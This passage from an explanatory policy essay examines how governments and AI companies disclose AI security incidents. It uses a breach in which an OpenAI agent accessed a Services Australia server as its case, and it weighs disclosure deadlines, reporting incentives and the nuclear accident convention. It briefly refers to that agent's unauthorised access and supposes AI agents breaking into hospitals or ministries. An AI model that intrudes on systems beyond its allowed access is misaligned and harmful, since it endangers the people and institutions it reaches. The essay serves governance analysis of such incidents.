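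Secrecy is sometimes necessary. If a company described an unfixed flaw to 90 governments, one of them might use it or leak it. The affected government also needs time to act before the news breaks, and the tabled messages show Australian staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But secrecy can also protect a company or a ministry from embarrassment. A deadline for disclosure would reduce that risk, such as a public account within 60 days unless the victim asks for more time. The Australian public got most of the details only because a senator demanded the documents.

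Companies hold most of the information, and they may hesitate to share it if reporting it could lead to a lawsuit or a new law. Australia's government already cites the breach as a reason for AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI nevertheless reported the incident and offered to brief the agency. A company with more to hide might have stayed silent, so governments that rely only on voluntary reports would mostly hear from the more cooperative companies. Governments could treat prompt reports leniently and punish concealment, but only where the law allows it.

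Distrust between the United States and China limits all these tools. Neither country signed the Paris Call, and each is building its own group of partners. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 other countries signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June, and that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It is unclear which officials would contact each other if a Chinese AI agent broke into the computer systems of a hospital in Europe, or an American one into those of a ministry in Beijing.

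The nuclear convention gives some reason for hope, because the Soviet Union and the United States both signed it on the day it opened, during the Cold War. Under it, countries share the facts about a release that others need to protect their people, but not military secrets. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was similarly limited, describing what the agent had and hadn't accessed on the server while revealing almost nothing about how the model worked. American and Chinese officials could exchange messages like that without trusting each other with anything more sensitive, provided each side had already told the other whom to contact.
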